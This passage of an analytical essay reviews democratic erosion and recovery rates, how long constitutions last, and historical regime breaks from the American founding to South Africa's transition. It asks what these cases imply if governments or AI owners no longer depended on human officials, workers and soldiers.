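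The best evidence will be whether Tisza gives up the advantages it inherited. It has said it wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). Magyar also promised a new constitution, to be written over at least a year and overseen by a nonpartisan body, as Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026) reported in October. In December the government was still preparing a public consultation on the rules for that process, according to Origo's *Magyar Péter több fontos bejelentést tett a kormányülés előtt* (2026).

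Hungary is encouraging evidence that citizens can undo a lawful concentration of power, but it was a fairly mild case. Orbán's government let an opponent campaign and let officials count the votes. It also needed European money, its citizens' taxes and officials who would follow orders. A ruler who controlled superintelligence might need none of these.

### How often democracies erode and recover

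Erosion has become much more common. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18. The 44 include dictatorships that became harsher as well as democracies in decline. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years.

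Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) studied how democracies withstand such declines, first by avoiding erosion and then, if it starts, by stopping it before democracy breaks down. Democracies have usually avoided erosion, though less often since the Cold War. Once erosion starts, only about a fifth avoid a breakdown, which is the figure von Knebel cites. The study counted 36 breakdowns since the early 1990s. Democracies with strong judicial limits on the government tended to be more resilient. That finding fits Hungary, where Fidesz weakened the courts early, but weak courts may also be a sign that a democracy was already in trouble.

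Countries have often restored democracy after it broke down. Scheppele cites a study by Marina Nord and colleagues of 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 in which a country reversed a slide towards autocracy. Of the 39 former democracies in the study that had broken down completely, 33 became democracies again. The study includes only countries that had already begun to turn back, so this 85% rate is not the chance of recovery for a country now in decline.

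Recoveries have also been fragile. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr found that 90% of the democracies that recovered in the last thirty years began another slide within five years. Magyar's government would be unusual if it avoided another slide, though such a slide need not end in dictatorship.

Democratic erosion today is slower and usually less violent than in the twentieth century, as the political scientist Staffan Lindberg observes in work that Re: Russia summarises. Hungarians had sixteen years to learn how to beat Orbán. If AI let a government replace its officials and police within two or three years, its opponents might get only one election in which to stop it. The recovery rates are also probably too optimistic for a country that no longer relies on human officials and soldiers, because they come entirely from countries where those people could change sides.

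## Historical cases in which the old order was broken, and what survived

Augustus, Hitler and Orbán kept most of the old offices because they found them useful. In other cases, people have openly replaced a constitution, as some of the more radical proposals for governing AI would require. Many of these breaks left courts, officials and property owners in place.

### How long constitutions last

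Only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), covered 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. It put the mean lifespan at 17 years and estimated that about 7% fail within two years and only 19% last fifty. The paper generally counts a constitution as replaced when people change it without following its own amendment procedure, so a replacement roughly amounts to a legal break.

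The worldwide figure exaggerates the risk to established democracies. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), Jones, a legal scholar, looked at 25 countries in Western Europe and North America. Their constitutions have lasted 43 years on average, and none of the 25 has written a new one this century. At the worldwide rate, they would have written more than twenty. Their record is a better base rate for a country like Canada or Germany, but it comes from 25 years in which none of them had a revolution or lost a war on its own territory.

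A country can adopt a new constitution without changing how it is governed. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, mostly under authoritarian rulers. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy without a new constitution, after heavily amending the one that the dictator Augusto Pinochet had commissioned. Drafters also borrow from the texts they discard. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced.

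### Why some constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues consider a ruler who wants more power than the constitution allows. A war or an economic crisis makes breaking the rules more tempting, and the main deterrent is the chance that others will resist. But an official who resists alone will probably lose his job and achieve nothing, so each official waits for the others. A clear written rule helps them act together. If a president stays in office a day after his final term ends, all his opponents can see the violation and respond at the same time. This works only if their refusal to cooperate would hurt the ruler, so a written rule would do less to restrain a ruler whose staff were obedient AI systems.

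People may be more willing to defend a constitution they helped to make. Public ratification was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies, but not in dictatorships, where referendums confer little real legitimacy.

Ease of amendment made one of the largest differences to how long a constitution lasted. By the paper's estimates, a constitution that is easier to amend than most has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, against 13% for one that is harder to amend than most. This is worrying for countries facing a rapid rise in machine intelligence, because a rigid constitution that suits a slowly changing society may fail when change is fast.

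Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second oldest still in use. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) attributes its longevity mainly to its flexibility. Norwegians have amended it 316 times, gradually turning a monarchy with a small electorate into a parliamentary democracy. But a general election must take place between an amendment's proposal and its adoption. If AI transformed society within a single four-year term, Norway's parliament could adopt only amendments proposed before the previous election.

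Some constitutions also last because rulers can amend them to get what they want. Several Latin American presidents have used amendments to remove the limits on their own re-election, and their constitutions still count as surviving in the data. Orbán likewise did not need to break Hungary's constitution, because his party had enough seats to rewrite it. A long-lived constitution is therefore good evidence of legal continuity but much weaker evidence that citizens can still remove their rulers.

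### The United States: a break that left the states standing

The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, could be changed only with the consent of all thirteen state legislatures. Congress could not levy taxes, and attempts to let it collect a duty on imports failed when Rhode Island refused in 1782 and New York refused a later version. In 1787 Congress called a convention solely to revise the Articles. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once conventions in nine states had approved it. Ginsburg and Melton describe the delegates as "a small group of men who ignored their mandate" (quoted in The Local, *Norway's constitution beats US rival*, 2014).

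James Madison, a delegate, argued that the Articles were a kind of treaty, which the states had broken so often that none was still bound by it. He also thought it absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, held a popular vote in 1788 and rejected the Constitution by about eleven to one. It joined in 1790, by 34 votes to 32 in its convention, after the United States Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

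Most people's lives depended much more on the states than on Congress. State legislatures kept meeting, state courts applied the same common law to debts and land, and the new Constitution recognised the debts of the old government. The national army had fewer than a thousand men, so most of the country's armed force remained in the state militias. Slavery also survived, and the Constitution required free states to return people who escaped from it.

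The American break was mild partly because the national government did little at the time. Germany or Canada could perhaps replace its national constitution in a similar way if its states or provinces kept running elections, courts and police. The American case is less reassuring for a country where one national AI system runs all three.

### France: an administration that outlived the king

On 17 June 1789 the representatives of France's commoners declared themselves a National Assembly, although no law allowed them to. King Louis XVI gathered troops around Paris, but some soldiers joined the crowd that stormed the Bastille on 14 July, and the king could not rely on the rest. Over the next few years, revolutionaries abolished noble privileges, the old high courts and the monarchy. Ginsburg and Melton count seven French constitutions written by the end of 1814.

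In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that the French Revolution had changed the government of France less than it seemed. Long before 1789, the king had sent officials called intendants to run the provinces. A parish that wanted to repair its priest's house needed permission from the royal council, which often took two or three years. Napoleon's prefects, who ran the departments from 1800, did much the same work as the intendants. Tocqueville thought that each new regime could seize the whole country by taking Paris, because the monarchy had already removed most of the local bodies that might have resisted.

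Continuity was less complete than this suggests. The Assembly abolished the intendants and let voters elect local administrators, so Napoleon had to rebuild central control after a decade of disorder. Later historians also found that the intendants depended more on persuading local notables than Tocqueville believed. But he was right that a central administration is useful to almost anyone who takes power. The French lost many of their new political freedoms under Napoleon and kept an efficient bureaucracy.

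An automated civil service might survive a change of regime for the same reason. This would help citizens who needed pensions paid and records kept during the change, but it would also mean a new ruler didn't have to win over thousands of officials.

### Japan and China: reform under foreign pressure

In the 1850s, a shogun, or military ruler, governed Japan, as his family had for two and a half centuries, and the emperor had little power. After American warships forced the country to open its ports, the shogun signed treaties that gave foreigners special privileges. Samurai from two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, seized the imperial palace in January 1868 and won the short civil war that followed. They called this a restoration of the emperor's rule, which made an armed takeover look like a return to lawful rule.

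The new government dismantled the old order in stages. In 1871 it assembled about 10,000 troops in Tokyo and ordered the lords of some 260 domains to give up their territories. It also took over the domains' debts and gave the lords a tenth of their former revenue, so most of them had good reason not to fight. It introduced conscription in 1873 and replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with government bonds in 1876.

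*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) uses the samurai as an example of people who lose their position when technology makes their skills unnecessary. Peasant conscripts with modern rifles could defeat expert swordsmen. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, the new army defeated them within months. But many samurai became officials, police officers and teachers, and former samurai led the government that abolished their class. They kept much of their influence because the new state still needed educated people. It also needed the conscripts, and almost all adult men received the vote in 1925.

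Japan's emperor granted the constitution of 1889 as a gift, and only about 1% of the population could vote in the first election. Elkins and colleagues describe the constitution as a way of consolidating authoritarian rule in the face of demands for democracy. Japan remade its state successfully in twenty years, but the reformers mainly wanted a state strong enough to resist foreign powers.

China's Qing dynasty faced similar pressure and reformed much later. In 1898 the emperor ordered rapid reforms, but after about a hundred days the Empress Dowager Cixi confined him to a palace and had six reformers executed. The court began adopting many of the same ideas in 1901, after another humiliating defeat by foreign armies. It built a modern army, created provincial assemblies and promised a constitution. In 1911 it appointed a cabinet made up mostly of Manchus, the dynasty's own ethnic group.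 Soldiers from the new army mutinied that October, most provinces soon declared independence, and the last emperor abdicated in February 1912.

Some of the Qing dynasty's reforms had armed and organised its opponents, and others had weakened people's reasons for loyalty to it. In 1905 the court abolished the examinations through which educated men had entered government for centuries. The economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia compared 262 prefectures and found that those with more examination places per head were more likely to take part in the 1911 revolution. A government whose AI systems replaced most graduate jobs might also turn ambitious young people against it.

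The contrast between Japan and China seems to favour early reform, but China had more than ten times Japan's population and had already had a civil war that killed at least twenty million people. Like Japan, Korea reformed from above under foreign pressure, in the 1890s, but Japan annexed it in 1910.

### South Africa: an unbroken chain of law

South Africa changed its rulers completely without a legal break. By 1990 neither the white government nor its opponents could defeat the other. The government had the army and the police, but the economy depended on Black workers, whose unions could shut much of it down. Sanctions had also made apartheid expensive. In 1990 the government began talks with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement.

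The ANC and the South African government each feared what the other would do with unchecked power. The ANC wanted an elected body to write the constitution, while the government wanted guarantees before it gave up control. They agreed on a three-step process.

1. In December 1993 the apartheid parliament passed an interim constitution, which gave every adult the vote and contained 34 principles that any final constitution had to respect.
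2. After the election of April 1994, the new parliament wrote the final text, which needed a two-thirds majority.
3. A new Constitutional Court then had to certify that the text complied with the 34 principles.

The court refused to certify the first text in September 1996. It found, among other faults, that the text made the bill of rights too easy to amend and gave the provinces too little power. Parliament revised the text, and the court approved it that December. The ANC had won 63% of the vote and could have defied the court, with some damage to itself, but it accepted the ruling.

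Other guarantees reduced the number of people with a reason to wreck the agreement. The interim constitution protected property, as well as civil servants' jobs and pensions. It also entitled large minority parties to cabinet seats for up to five years. Joe Slovo, the Communist leader who had proposed many of these temporary concessions, argued that the ANC could not risk having the army and the civil service work against it.

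Around 14,000 people died in political violence during South Africa's transition between 1990 and 1994. The guarantees also preserved much of the wealth that whites had gained under apartheid. A government audit in 2017 found that white people, under a tenth of the population, still owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals.

This is the most useful precedent for a planned transition to new institutions, because it had agreed principles, a referee, and concessions that expired. The two sides also made the bargain while each could still hurt the other. Citizens and the owners of powerful AI might reach a similar agreement while employers still need workers, but the owners would have much less reason to offer one after that.

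### The American South: new laws and the same landowners

Economic power was even more persistent in the American South. After the Civil War ended in 1865, constitutional amendments abolished slavery and then forbade states to deny the vote because of race. Around 2,000 Black men held public office in the following years. But the large planters mostly kept their land, and by the end of the century Southern states had taken the vote from nearly all Black citizens. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

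*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains how a change in formal rules can have little effect. In its model, landowners want cheap labour and workers want a competitive wage. Democracy gives workers more legal power, so landowners have a reason to spend more on de facto power, such as through bribery, lobbying or armed gangs. This extra spending can offset some or all of the reform's effect.

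Suppose cheap labour is worth 30 a year to landowners, and keeping control of politics costs them 10. Workers then gain the vote, which raises the cost of control to 15. The landowners will pay the extra 5 because they still come out 15 ahead, so wages don't change. A reform works only if it raises the cost of control above 30 or makes control worth less than it costs. A small elite can also resist reform more easily than a large one, because each member keeps more of what his own spending wins.

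The Southern record fits this quite well. Paramilitary groups such as the Ku Klux Klan attacked Black voters and officeholders while the amendments protecting them remained in force. Federal troops made this violence riskier for a time, but in 1877 Washington stopped using them to protect Republican governments in the South. The historian Jonathan Wiener found that about 43% of the richest planters in part of Alabama in 1860 were still among the richest in 1870, close to the rate for the previous decade. *The persistence of de facto power* (Ager 2013), a study of Southern counties between 1840 and 1960, found that during Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention after the war, planters were better able to sustain land prices and plantation crops in counties where they had more de facto power.

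The owners of the leading AI companies would resemble the landowners in the model, since they would be few and have a lot to protect. A law that gave citizens a share of AI profits might achieve little if the owners could spend a small part of those profits on weakening it.

The comparison also complicates the view that being needed protects people. Planters repressed Black workers largely because they needed their labour and did not want to pay a fair wage for it. Owners whose machines did all the work would lose that motive for repression, though they might still want to avoid taxes. Machines were replacing cotton pickers in the years before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 restored the vote to Black Southerners, although mass protest and federal enforcement did more to bring that about.

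### The comparison with colonised peoples

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the industrial revolution may be the wrong precedent for AGI. He explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome whose closest parallel would be colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies. In this scenario, owners of AI no longer need other people's labour, and wealthy families use robots to supply their own households. These families trade so little that the state struggles to tax them, and they stop sharing a common life with everyone else.

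Carvalho also expects people to become less capable. When an AI system outperforms 85% of human programmers, fewer students will bother to learn programming, so the same system might outperform 95% of the next generation without improving. Children would then have fewer skilled adults to learn from. He compares this to what happened to indigenous communities that could no longer practise their old way of life and struggled to join the new one.

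There is little evidence so far for such a collapse. Carvalho himself reports that AI has raised productivity in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. He also describes how people improved at the board game Go by studying the program that had beaten the champion, and how one player later beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. People may keep learning skills they enjoy even when nobody will pay for them, though enjoyment is a less reliable way to sustain a society's knowledge than paid work.

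Besides superior technology, colonists also brought diseases that killed a large part of the population in the Americas and Australia. They seized land by force, took children from their families and banned religious ceremonies. Most of the people they ruled had no vote and little protection from the colonists' courts. Citizens of a liberal democracy would start with votes, property and a government that still needed them. Their position would be comparable only if they had already lost most of these.

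The colonial record offers a rough test of what happens when a much stronger group doesn't need a weaker one. In Tasmania, British settlers wanted land for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal labour. Violence and disease killed most of the Aboriginal population within about thirty years. In Peru, the Spanish wanted workers for their silver mines, so they preserved many indigenous communities and ruled through local nobles. But from 1573 they forced those communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the mines. The economist Melissa Dell found that more than four centuries later, households in the affected districts consumed about 25% less than those in neighbouring districts.

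Māori in New Zealand had more power to resist because they had bought large numbers of muskets before Britain claimed the islands. They obtained a treaty in 1840 and four seats in parliament in 1867, but by 1900 they had lost most of their land. These differences have many causes, including population density and disease, but they suggest that a need for labour gives the strong a reason to keep people alive, while decent treatment depends more on whether those people can resist.

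Carvalho's comparison is therefore a poor forecast of how a democracy would first lose its institutions. It is more relevant to what might happen afterwards, if the owners of AI controlled all armed force and wanted the land or energy that other people were using.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Time taken | Who held force | Legal continuity | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
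| United States, 1787–90 | 3 years | Mostly state militias | Broken | State governments, common law, slavery |
| France, 1789–1800 | 11 years | Armed crowds and the army, then Napoleon | Broken repeatedly | Central administration, after rebuilding |
| Japan, 1868–89 | 21 years | Two domains' armies, then conscripts | Broken, but presented as a restoration | The throne and many samurai officials |
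| China, 1901–12 | 11 years | The new army and its commanders | Broken by revolt | Provincial elites and army commanders |
| American South, 1865–1904 | 39 years | Federal troops, then white paramilitaries and state governments | New amendments stayed in force but lost much of their effect | Planters' land and cheap Black labour |
| South Africa, 1990–97 | 7 years | The existing army, joined by former guerrillas | Unbroken | Courts, officials, property |

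Legal continuity did not reliably predict how well people fared. Americans who already had political rights kept them through a legal break, while Black Southerners lost theirs even though the amendments meant to protect them remained in force. Control of armed force usually mattered more, although in South Africa the army accepted a settlement that strikes and sanctions had helped to bring about.

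Six cases are far too few to estimate how likely a good outcome is, and historians know them well partly because of how they ended. Choosing Korea instead of Japan would make reform from above look much less promising. Each case also has several plausible explanations, and nobody can test how the Meiji Restoration would have gone without the foreign warships.

The most serious limit on the comparison, which a larger sample would not remove, is that every new ruler in the table needed many people to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and fight. That need is a large part of why Japan's reformers found posts for former samurai, and why the ANC guaranteed the jobs of officials who had administered apartheid. A government with AI systems that could do all this work would have less reason to make such offers, and we cannot learn from the cases in the table whether it would make them anyway.
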